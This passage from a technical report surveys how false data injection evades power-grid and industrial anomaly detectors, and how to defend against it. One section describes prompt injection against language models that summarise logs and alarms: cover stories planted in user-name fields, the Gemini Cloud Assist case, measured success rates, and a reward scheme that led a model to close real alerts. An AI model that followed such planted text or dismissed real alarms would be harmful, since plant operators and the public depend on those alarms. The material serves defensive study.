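The DC model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids. The AC model also includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power, and its equations are nonlinear. But *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the same weakness exists in the AC model. If false readings satisfy the AC equations closely enough, the size of the residual cannot reliably distinguish them from true ones. The same applies to autoencoders and other learned detectors that score how well readings fit together.

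*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) showed this on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard simulated test network. False readings that satisfied the AC equations shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees. The average residual score was 43.6 both with and without the attack, and the test flagged nothing.

### What the attacker must know and control

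An attacker needs to know H and to control every reading that the false state would change. These readings can come from a small share of the meters, because changing the angle at one bus affects only nearby readings. In the 300-bus test system, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually introduce a chosen error into one state variable by changing the readings of 10 of the 1,122 meters.

They also point out several practical obstacles to an attack. The grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre knows the current one. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might notice that something is wrong, and the harm depends on how they use the estimate.

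Later research weakens the objection that attackers know too little about the grid. *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) shows that knowing one section of the grid can be enough for an undetectable attack. Xiao and Weng find that an attacker can learn from historical readings instead of needing the exact model, so operators have reason to protect old records as well as live data.

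Attacks are still riskier for attackers who don't know the grid's full layout. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, these attackers were the easiest to detect because they made large, inconsistent changes. An attack designed with the DC model passed the AC test only when the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the layout.

### Protecting selected meters

Operators do not have to protect every meter to defeat the attack in the DC model. An attacker cannot change a protected reading, so the false vector must be zero there. If P contains the rows of H that belong to protected meters, an undetectable attack has to satisfy

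Pc = 0

If those rows include n independent ones, the only solution is c = 0, so the estimate has no error. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* calls such a group a set of basic measurements and shows that protecting one such set is both necessary and sufficient. The 300-bus system has 299 unknown angles, so its operator would have to protect at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, and those meters would have to include 299 with independent rows. Two meters at opposite ends of the same line, for example, count as only one.

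Operators can also verify some state variables independently, for instance with phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. If protecting the whole grid costs too much, they can start with its most important parts. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) treats the grid as a graph and gives exact and approximate methods for finding the fewest meters operators must secure to protect a chosen set of state variables.

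In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough to raise an alarm. If the first meter still reads 0.5 while the attacker changes the others to −0.6 and 1.2, the residual has a length of 0.091. But the true reading has the largest residual relative to its expected error, so software that automatically removes the worst reading would discard it and accept the false estimate of 0.6. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Data Attacks on Power Grids*, show that such attacks can succeed even on systems that resist undetectable attacks. The software should therefore never discard a protected reading until a person has checked it.

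Which meters to protect also depends on the grid's layout. When a line is out of service, a protected meter on it gives no information about the voltage angles at its ends, so operators need spare protected meters or must choose a new set to protect.

### What a learned detector can still use

If false readings fit the grid's equations perfectly, a detector needs other evidence that they are false. It can compare readings over time. Voltage angles usually change gradually, so a sudden shift may be suspicious even if every set of readings is consistent. A detector can also compare the estimated state with load forecasts. If the estimate implies that a town is using twice as much power as forecast, the discrepancy should be investigated.

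Detectors can also check measurements against the usual pattern across the grid. Loads tend to rise and fall together, so the voltages at different buses do too. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, built the grid's structure into a neural network. On simulated 118- and 300-bus systems with New York load data, the neural network's best F1 scores were 0.94 for detecting attacks and 0.85 for locating them.

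Hoque and colleagues compared two tests for detecting false data, one based on changes over time and the other on patterns across the network. The forecast test predicts a voltage angle from its recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. The pattern test learns how the voltages normally vary together and measures departures from that pattern. The researchers introduced false data gradually, running 50 attacks at each speed, and set both tests to a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent of normal sequences. The table shows the share of attacks each test detected.

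| Change per time step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecast test fails on slow changes because its trend adapts to them. The pattern test responds to the total error, however slowly it builds up, but it missed half of the slowest attacks on the larger network. An attacker could also get past it by changing several voltages in a normal-looking combination. The load data was synthetic, so real but unusual conditions might cause more false alarms. Even the 5 percent target is high. The sequences on the larger network were 40 steps long, so a control centre that estimated the state every minute would get almost two false alarms a day.

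Monitoring network traffic does little to detect an attacker who changes only the values in ordinary messages. On recorded traffic from power-grid equipment, Hoque and colleagues' monitor detected 98 percent of attacks that blocked reports but only 11 percent of those that changed values.

### Training on simulated attacks

Labelled attacks are scarce, so researchers train classifiers on simulated ones. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) scaled Texas load records to two test networks and calculated 8,000 normal snapshots for each. They added 1 percent random meter noise and created a = Hc attacks that shifted one or two state variables by 5 percent.

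Three classifiers trained on this data recognized the same type of attack almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 1.00. The researchers then tested them on false readings generated by neural networks trained on past data, using three kinds of generator on each of the two power networks. A neural-network classifier scored 0 in all six tests, and a support vector machine scored 0 in four. Boosted decision trees did best, but scored only between 0.52 and 0.69. The classifiers had apparently learned what the simulated attacks looked like, much as Kus and colleagues' classifiers had on the gas pipeline.

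The standard residual test caught at most 5 percent of the generated attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate. But the generated readings fitted the equations too well, because the generators reproduced the predictable part of the readings and smoothed out much of the random noise. On the 14-bus system, the median squared residual, weighted by meter accuracy, was about 40 for normal data and between 2 and 10 for the attacks.

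A test that also raises an alarm for unusually small residuals detected 89 to 99 percent of these attacks, with false alarms on about 4 percent of normal snapshots. The test needs no examples of attacks, and any control centre that runs the standard test already calculates the residual. Three ordinary anomaly detectors trained on normal residuals caught at most 6 percent of the attacks, because they look for readings far from the normal data and the attack readings were too close to the centre of that data. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to the new test, and it would not detect the original a = Hc attack, which leaves the noise unchanged.

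### When the network layout or the load changes

Operators switch lines in and out of service, and each switch changes the measurement matrix H. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained detectors on one layout of the 14-bus system and tested them on three others. The training data included examples of the generated attacks.

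| What the detector reads | F1 on the original layout | F1 on changed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Every meter's residual | 0.980 | 0.002 to 0.441 |
| Total squared residual | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The total squared residual works on other layouts because its normal average depends on the number of surplus readings, m − n, which is 41 here whichever lines are in service. Individual readings and residuals depend on the layout. For the detector that uses meter readings directly, training on up to ten layouts raised F1 to only about 0.5.

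The residual method requires the control centre to know the grid's current layout and assumes that errors in different meters are unrelated. When the researchers simulated related errors, the F1 score of a version trained only on normal data fell from about 0.96 to 0.64.

*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) warns that load changes can also make a detector outdated. It recommends methods that prioritize recent data when conditions change. One of them, ADWIN, uses a long history while the data is stable and a shorter one after a change. A detector that adapts this way could also adapt to an attacker's slow changes, so the safeguards for retraining apply here too.

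A classifier's performance can drop within minutes. Hoque and colleagues tested one on short recordings of electrical readings and network traffic that covered normal operation and five kinds of attack. Its average F1 was 0.96 when they shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets, but 0.88 when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. They attribute most of the drop to changing conditions, though they don't identify load as the cause. Even 0.88 may be too high, because each kind of attack came from a separate recording and the classifier may have learned to recognize the recordings.

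### Small changes with large effects

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) examines attacks that barely change the meter readings because they target parts of the grid's state that the meters measure only weakly. If a reading changes by 0.01 for each unit of a state variable, an attacker can shift the estimate of that variable by 0.1 by altering the reading by only 0.001. Random noise also disturbs the estimate, but an attacker can keep pushing it in the same direction.

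The researchers simulated networks with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses, using load data from a Pittsburgh utility and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in the grid's standard units. They assumed the attacker controlled all the meters and had plenty of historical data. The attack shifted the estimated state by more than 5 percent, while the residual error stayed at about 0.00005.

The comparison covered four existing detectors. Isolation forest failed on every network. An LSTM and a transformer worked on the 14-bus system, but on larger networks they had trouble identifying when the attack took place and raised false alarms after it ended. An autoencoder did better on the larger networks but did not respond on the smallest. With the AC model, none of the four was reliable. The comparison plots each detector's output around an attack but gives no detection rates, so it is better evidence that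 these detectors can fail than of how often they fail.

Li and colleagues' own detector learns which combinations of readings normally stay close to zero because of the grid's equations, and flags snapshots where they do not. It scales each snapshot as a whole because scaling each sensor separately, as many monitors do, distorts these relations. The detector found the attacks on all four networks with both models, though its scores were noisier with the AC model. It worked with noise up to about 0.01. On the 14-bus system, an attacker could cause a 5 percent error undetected once the noise reached about 0.08.

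Missing meters also weakened the detector. On the 14-bus system, its F1 score fell by less than 0.2 when fewer than six meters were missing, but averaged slightly below 0.71 when ten were missing, about half of the system's meters. The 118-bus system could lose almost 135 meters before the F1 score fell by 0.2.

The new detector is consistent with Liu, Ning and Reiter's proof. It works because the attacker has to estimate the grid's equations from noisy data and gets them slightly wrong. The resulting mismatch shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as many records would halve it. An attacker who knew the equations exactly would leave no mismatch to detect. Adding meters where the state is weakly measured would help whichever detector a control centre uses.

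### Attackers who target the detector

A detector that scores well against simulated attacks can score poorly against an attacker who takes it into account. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,200 normal snapshots of the 14-bus system and 1,200 with consistent false data, which left the residual unchanged. The detector's F1, averaged over the normal and attack classes, was 0.97. Its inputs included the measurements as well as the residual, so it could learn that the simulated attacks tended to put the grid in unusual states.

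The researchers then searched for consistent false data that this detector would classify as normal, and the score fell to 0.33, which a detector would get on balanced data by labeling everything normal. A detector given only the residuals, simulated traffic data or both flagged 6 to 7 percent of consistent attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate, even though these attacks had not been chosen to evade it.

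In a version of the test in which some lines had no meters, adversarial training (training on examples of attacks designed to evade the detector) raised the share of such attacks the detector caught from 26 to 53 percent, but lowered its score on ordinary test data from 0.89 to 0.84. The researchers also tried randomized smoothing, in which the detector classifies many noisy copies of its input and takes a majority vote. On the recorded data, this raised the score under attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but the detector then flagged 9.1 percent of normal half-second windows, or about 11 a minute.

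## Language models that read logs and alarms

The monitors described so far calculate a score from numbers. A newer kind uses a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to summarise alarms, rank them by urgency or answer operators' questions about them. Its input is text, including log entries, device names, support tickets and maintenance notes, so it can use information that an autoencoder cannot, such as a note that a pump is out for repair. But outsiders can write some of that text, and a false note can mislead the model much as a false reading misleads an autoencoder.

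*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong and Youssef, 2026) describes a detector for Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Software turns each exchange of messages into a short string of codes. A language model then labels the exchange normal or critical and lists the codes it relied on, and an analyst reviews that list. Kong and Youssef intend the system to supplement ordinary detectors.

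### Use in control rooms

There is little public evidence that language models are used in working control rooms or handle live alarms. Utilities use AI to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), and *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes decision support for a transmission control room.

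CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, describes language models as used mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It warns of malicious instructions in a model's input, invented answers, and operators who miss safety information because the AI missed it. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

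### How planted text reaches the model

A language model receives its instructions and the data it should analyse as one stream of text. Applications have no reliable way to keep the two apart, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains. An attacker can exploit this by planting text in the data, a technique called prompt injection.

Suppose someone tries to log in to a controller through a plant's remote-access gateway, which records the attempt:

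| Field | Who determines the content | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Gateway | 02:14 |
| Event | Gateway | Failed login |
| Source | Gateway | Unfamiliar foreign address |
| User name | Anyone who can reach the login page | (a sentence describing the login as approved maintenance) |

An attacker can type a sentence into the user name field when logging in to a plant's gateway, and a language model that reads the log may then report the activity as routine maintenance. The attacker doesn't need a valid password, because the gateway logs failed attempts too. A fixed rule that counts failed logins would raise an alarm regardless of the wording of the user name. Attackers could also insert text through a contractor's ticket, an email to the maintenance desk, or the name that a new device announces on the network.

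Researchers found this weakness in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarizes log entries. Text planted in an entry could influence the summary, for example to show the user a link to a fraudulent site (Tenable, 2025, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*). The user had to click to see the full entry, so the planted text was easy to miss. By March 2025, Google had stopped the summaries from displaying clickable links. This makes fraudulent links less dangerous, but it would not prevent planted text from changing a summary's description of an event.

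### Success rates in IT systems

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, on synthetic security logs. Each test used 200 logs, 120 of them from attacks, with text planted in one field of each attack log. The model had to classify the logs, summarise them or recommend a response. The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of planted text made the model dismiss or play down an attack.

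| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, imitation of the system's own formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, imitation of formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
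| Recommend, false claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, imitation of formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. The model usually left the attack out or described it mildly rather than calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Across all the tests, the average success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defence to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. Those averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, one of which was a direct order to ignore previous instructions. For the two kinds in the table, the average fell from about 51 to 24 percent.

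In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked language-model agents that diagnose faults in web applications and can run commands to fix them. The attacker sent faulty requests from outside to plant a false diagnosis and a harmful "repair" in the logs. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90 percent of 180 trials (96 percent with GPT-4o and 84 percent with the newer GPT-4.1). Ten standard prompt-injection texts never worked, and the agent recognised them as malicious in more than half of the runs.

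A current model did better against similar tactics. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computers and had Gemini models decide which security alerts to close. The attacker wrote cover stories into fields such as a program's command line, saw the model's verdict and tried again. Of the attack alerts that the models had not already closed by mistake, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 22 percent after one attempt and 56 percent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 percent after one attempt and still 17 percent within four.

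In all three studies, plausible claims worked far better than direct orders. A plant that tests its monitor only with direct orders could therefore wrongly conclude that the monitor is safe.

None of these studies used industrial data. The same weakness should exist in industrial plants, because any language model that reads logs mixes instructions with data, but attacks may succeed at different rates there. Much of a plant's data consists of numbers and fixed device names, which leave attackers less room to plant text. But a cover story about maintenance would sound normal in a plant that contractors visit regularly.

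### A simulated nuclear control room

The closest industrial evidence comes from language models that operate a plant rather than monitor it. In Lee, Choi and colleagues' *NRT-Bench* (2026), five agents ran a text-based simulation of a nuclear plant. Attackers posed as regulators or managers, forged supplier advisories and draft procedures, or sent messages through a compromised assistant. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks of up to ten messages each against four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7 and 12.1 percent of the attacks ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

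No attack defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. If the plant had carried out an action only when all four models agreed, it might have withstood every attack. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case, because an attacker could adapt to all four models.

Adding a language model as a safety adviser had mixed effects. In one scenario with all the other safeguards on, the adviser reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8 to 1.4 percent but raised it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3 to 43.1 percent. The Claude-based adviser often approved requests that the GPT-based one rejected. Each figure comes from about 72 attacks and a single random seed, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a plant that replaces the model in its monitor should repeat its safety tests.

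### Errors without an attacker

Language models also dismiss real alarms when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one of Canale's simulations, the detectors found 39 attacks. Gemini 4 then closed every alert for 12 of them, and Flash-Lite did so for 17. The models also cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but a plant could still be worse off, because one missed attack may matter more than a month of unnecessary checks.

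Every event the models cited in this test existed, so checking citations would not have revealed the missing attacks. A model may still invent an explanation when it has to suggest a cause that the data does not contain. If a tank level falls and no log explains why, the model could blame a stuck valve, which may sound convincing even if nobody has checked the valve.

Training can make omissions more common. Canale trained a small model with rewards of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If p is the probability that an alert is real, the average rewards are

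closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by closing any alert that has less than a 40 percent chance of being real. After this training, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 percent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36 percent. Canale considers the rewards a likely cause of the increase but could not confirm this.

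### Old or altered reference documents

A language model may answer questions by searching a store of manuals, procedures and past tickets and adding the passages that best match the question to its input. If those passages are out of date, an answer that follows them will be wrong. For instance, SWaT's operators allowed lower tank levels by 2020 than they had in 2015, so a model that relied on a 2015 manual would label those levels abnormal. There seem to be no measurements of how often this happens at working plants.

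An attacker can also change a document that the model reads. Raising a tank's alarm limit from 900 to 1,050 mm in a stored manual could lead the model to describe a dangerous level of 1,000 mm as normal. A filter for suspicious commands would not catch the false limit, because it contains no instruction. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) studies instructions hidden in industrial documents that language models use to write compliance paperwork. It found no earlier research that directly addressed such attacks.

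Old tickets carry a similar risk. If the model's own summaries go into the ticket store, the model can retrieve a wrong explanation months later and use it as a reference.

Operators can catch some of these errors if each answer shows the passage it is based on and the document's revision date. It is better to take alarm limits directly from the control system's current settings, and withdrawn manuals should be removed from the document store.

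### Replacing free text with structured fields

Pasquini and colleagues stopped all of their attacks by hiding outsiders' text from the model. During set-up, their software sends a harmless marker through every public entry point, looks for it in the logs, and marks the fields where it appears as untrusted. Later it replaces each value in those fields with a label. In the login example, the model would receive "User 12" instead of the sentence about maintenance. It would still receive the failed login and the foreign address, and could detect 40 attempts by User 12. Staff can still read the original log.

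The method fails if the set-up misses a field or if the text has no regular structure. It also doesn't protect against altered manuals. Maintenance notes are harder to handle because their free text is often the useful part. A plant could replace some of that text with fixed entries for the equipment, the reason, and the start and end times, and accept entries only from staff who have logged in.

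Another design keeps the readings away from the model. In *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026), the language model only translates an operator's question into a database query, and ordinary software runs the query and checks the readings against limits. A badly translated question could still leave out the relevant hour, so operators should be able to see the query.

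Structured fields do not stop false values from reaching the model. A tank level falsified to 700 mm is still a valid number, so the model will report it as readily as a true one.

### Separating reading from acting

The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' study could run commands on the servers whose logs they read, so a false log entry could lead directly to a harmful change. A plant can avoid this by not letting a model that reads outside text close alarms, change thresholds or command equipment.

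Even if a language model can't take action itself, people may act on its bad advice. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, GPT-4o mini could not take action, but it advised against action on up to 39 percent of the attacks. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents add true details to the attacker's false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which could make the diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

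A language model can diagnose a problem correctly and still give bad advice. For example, it might identify a leak but recommend closing a valve that supplies a hospital. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice to industrial operators, checks separately whether valid evidence supports an action, whether the rules permit it and whether it is physically adequate.

### Keeping the original alarms

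If the original alarms stay on the screen next to the summary, operators can notice what it leaves out. Google's tool made this harder by putting the full log entry behind a click. During a flood of alarms, nobody will check every alarm against the summary, but a simple program can. If 40 alarms arrive and the summary accounts for only 37, the program can list the other three. That check would not catch a summary that mentions an alarm but understates its seriousness, so the display should also keep each alarm's original priority.

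### Rules that the model cannot silence

Canale's complete system applies fixed rules before the language model receives an alert. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model may close any other alert only if it classifies the alert as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks, and the fixed rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's decision. The model, Gemini 4, missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three more simulations, it missed 4 of 23 attacks. An attacker who wrote cover stories failed to hide any of seven targeted attacks, but with so few attempts, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 35 percent.

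The rule based on the detectors' risk score is more reliable than the one based on the model's confidence. The small models that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the confidence rule blocked nothing.

The nuclear simulation also had a lock, a fixed rule in ordinary code that blocks attempts to switch off certain alarms. Attacks that tried to mask a pressure alarm succeeded 7.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, and Lee and colleagues credit the lock for these low rates. But the lock was on in only half of those tests. In the replayed attacks, the same tactic caused the loss of a safety function in 7 of 18 attempts against another model, Gemma 4. The results therefore do not show how much the lock helped.

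At a plant, the equivalent is to send fixed-limit alarms directly to the operators and let the language model add comments but never remove an alarm. This protects only alarms raised by something other than the model. The complete system found just 17 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had not used to tune the detectors.

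## Proving where data came from and that it was not changed

Many of the attacks described so far change a reading, a file or a document after a legitimate source has produced it. Cryptographic checks can reveal such a change even if the new value looks normal, because they test where the data came from and whether it was changed, not whether it is plausible. For the same reason, they cannot detect a reading that was false from the start.

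### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. If someone changes a single tank level in a week of data from 700 to 701 mm, about 60 of those characters change. An engineer who kept the original hash can recompute it and see that the file changed, but not which reading. Harmless differences also change the hash, such as exporting the same readings as 700.0 instead of 700, so engineers should keep the original file rather than rely on exporting the data again.

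A hash stored next to its file offers little protection, because an intruder who changes the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem because the signer computes it from the hash with a private key, and an intruder without that key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

For frequent messages, an option that requires less computation is a message authentication code. The sender and receiver both compute it with the same secret key, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them wrote the message. Systems often combine the methods and still depend on public keys even when a shared key protects most of the traffic, according to CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024).

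Future quantum computers may be able to forge many of today's signatures. *AMORT-V1* (2026), which describes a way to check controllers' software, points out that a controller bought now will still be in service by then. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures for training data. Engineers can sign an archive of training data again with a new method in an afternoon, but replacing the method in hundreds of controllers could take years.

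### Protecting readings in transit

Several common industrial protocols, including Modbus, DNP3 and CIP, have authenticated versions that attach a code or signature to each message. If an attacker on the link changes a tank level from 700 to 600 mm, the check at the receiving end fails. If the attacker instead records a valid message and resends it later, its code is still valid, so the protocol also needs a counter, a timestamp or a changing key to detect the replay.

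This protection would have blocked Erba and colleagues' concealment attacks, including full replay, on the link to the SCADA software. The attacker would have to take over a device at one end of the link instead.

Authentication does not require encryption, which hides a message's content. Control engineers have argued that encryption can be dangerous in their systems, where availability and integrity matter more than secrecy; Sandia National Laboratories (2024) describes the dispute. The US government's guide to zero trust, an approach that trusts no device or user by default, largely supports their view. The guide, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with four other departments and agencies, prioritizes signing over encryption inside the control network but calls for encrypting data that enters or leaves it.

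Plant operators also have to decide what happens when a check fails. A controller that rejects every unverified reading could stop a process because a certificate has expired, but a training run can wait a day. Operators could therefore let the controller keep using the reading, raise an alarm, and exclude the reading from training until someone finds the cause.

### Adoption and cost

Most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agency said that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. Some are newer, such as the secure version of Modbus, which dates from 2018. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as limited and calls this understandable, given how long plants keep their equipment.

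Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 OT devices that anyone could reach over the internet. The most common protocol was Modbus TCP, which has no authentication. They note that in 2024 the FrostyGoop malware used Modbus TCP to send commands that cut off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings. The count includes some decoys and excludes devices behind firewalls, so it does not show what share of plants lack authentication.

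CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why adoption of secure OT protocols is so slow. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the resulting guide, published in February 2026. Operators wanted signed messages, but said that upgrading a component could cost as much as its original price, sometimes plus a licence fee. Most found certificates difficult to manage and relied on outside help. Many also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

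Operators also worried about delays. Some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may not be able to sign them in time. This is a good reason to exempt those messages, but a weak one for not authenticating the readings that a monitor uses, since many historians store only one value per second.

A secure protocol protects a connection only if it is configured properly. OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol, has built-in authentication and encryption, but in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) found problematic settings on 92 percent of the systems they could reach over the internet, and security functions switched off on 24 percent. Systems exposed to the internet are probably worse configured than most, and the scan is six years old. But CISA still warns that plants often disable such features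 to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older devices.

### Adding authentication to old equipment

Some controllers will never support an authenticated protocol. Siemens added authentication and encryption to its controller protocol in 2014, for example, but Rodda and Mavroudis note that the older S7-300 controllers could not take the update. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a notice to US water utilities, predicts that the industry will be compensating for insecure protocols for decades.

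The usual remedy is a gateway, a small computer that reads the old device over its original protocol and passes the values on over a secure one. Sain and colleagues built one called SigmaServer and tested it with an imitation of an insecure Modbus temperature controller. Readings took less than 2.6 milliseconds end to end. That delay would use up most of a 3-millisecond limit, but it makes no practical difference when monitoring a tank level.

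A gateway does not protect data on its insecure side, so an attacker on the cable between the controller and the gateway can change a value, and the gateway will then authenticate the false one. The cable should therefore be short and behind a locked door. The gateway is also an attractive target because it handles data from many devices, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners warn in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*.

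Wolleswinkel and Ferrari (2026), in *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme*, propose hiding an authentication code in each reading. The sending device replaces the last L bits of each value, which carry the finest detail, with bits computed from the rest of the value and a secret key that changes with every message. The message stays the same length, so the protocol and the controller's program need no changes. A separate detector raises an alarm if the code is wrong but never blocks the reading.

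Such a short code is easy to guess once and hard to guess repeatedly. If the detector tries r successive keys, in case some messages were lost, the chance that an attacker can falsify T readings in a row without an alarm is at most

[1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)ʳ]ᵀ

With a four-bit code and three keys, one false reading has an 18 percent chance of passing, but the chance that five in a row all pass is about 0.02 percent.

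This method makes readings less precise. If a 16-bit value covers a tank level from 0 to 1,200 mm, four random bits add an error of less than 0.3 mm. With a 12-bit value, the error can reach 4.4 mm. A monitor trained on older, more precise data might mistake this noise for an anomaly, so engineers would need to retrain it. The method also needs a sensor or transmitter that can compute the code, which rules out a sensor that sends only an electric current.

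### Protecting the historian

A data diode is a gateway whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. NCSC recommends a one-way transfer to copy the historian to a second one in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network. Analysts and a monitor outside the plant then query the copy. An intruder in the office network cannot use that link to reach the original historian or the controllers. If the plant has to cut its other connections during an attack, it can leave the diode running so the monitor still receives data.

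NCSC stresses that a diode ensures only that data flows in one direction. It passes false readings as well as true ones, and someone on the office side can still tamper with the copy.

Append-only storage, which accepts new records but does not let anyone change old ones, addresses the tampering. One way to make changes visible is to link the records with hashes. If H is the hash function, each record gets the value

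hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Because each hash depends on the one before it, changing a tank level recorded in March alters every later hash. An intruder with full control of the database could recompute them all, so the plant should sign the latest hash once a day and store it outside the database. The intruder could then make unnoticed changes only to records added since the last signature.

Corrections go into the record as new entries. If a sensor read 20 mm too high for a week, the original values stay, and the corrected values are added after them with a name and a reason. NSA and its partners recommend this kind of signed, append-only record, although they accept that plants may eventually need to delete old material.

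### From a week of readings to a signed model

A provenance record lists where a dataset came from and everything that people did to it afterwards. For a plant that logs once a second, the record for one week of training data might look like this:

| Step | What the record contains | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Dates, list of sensors, 604,800 records, hash of the file | Historian administrator |
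| Correction | 2,400 records removed for a 40-minute pump repair, number of the work order, hash of the new file | Process engineer |
| Labels | 602,400 records marked normal, reasons for the decision, hash of the label file | Process engineer |
| Training | Hashes of the data and labels, software version, settings | Data engineer |
| Approval | Hash of a package with the model, sensor scales and threshold | Person responsible for the monitor |

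Before training starts, the software checks every signature and hash. NSA and its partners advise stopping the run and auditing the database if it fails its certificate check. The monitor should make a similar check before it loads a new model, especially if someone carries the file into the plant on a USB stick. The next table shows what these checks would reveal.

| Change | Check that reveals it |
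|---|---|
| An attacker alters a level between the controller and SCADA | Message authentication |
| An intruder overwrites last month's readings in the historian | Comparison with the append-only copy |
| Someone deletes rows from the exported file | Hash of the file |
| Someone without a signing key marks an attack as normal | Signature on the labels |
| An authorised engineer marks an attack as normal | None, but the record shows who did it and why |
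| Someone raises the alarm threshold from 0.002 to 0.04 | Signature on the model package |
| An attacker falsifies the sensor's signal | None |

The threshold belongs in the signed package because changing that one number can silence a monitor without touching its model.

This chain needs five signatures for the whole week, while authenticating every message from a controller that reports once a second would need 604,800 authentication codes. The chain also requires no change to the controllers. But it starts at the export, so it cannot detect changes made to the readings before then.

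A provenance record is also useful after an attack. If investigators find that an intruder controlled a level sensor from March 1, engineers can look up which models were trained on data from that sensor recorded since then. Without the record, they might have to discard every model, or guess which one is safe to restore.

### False readings with valid signatures

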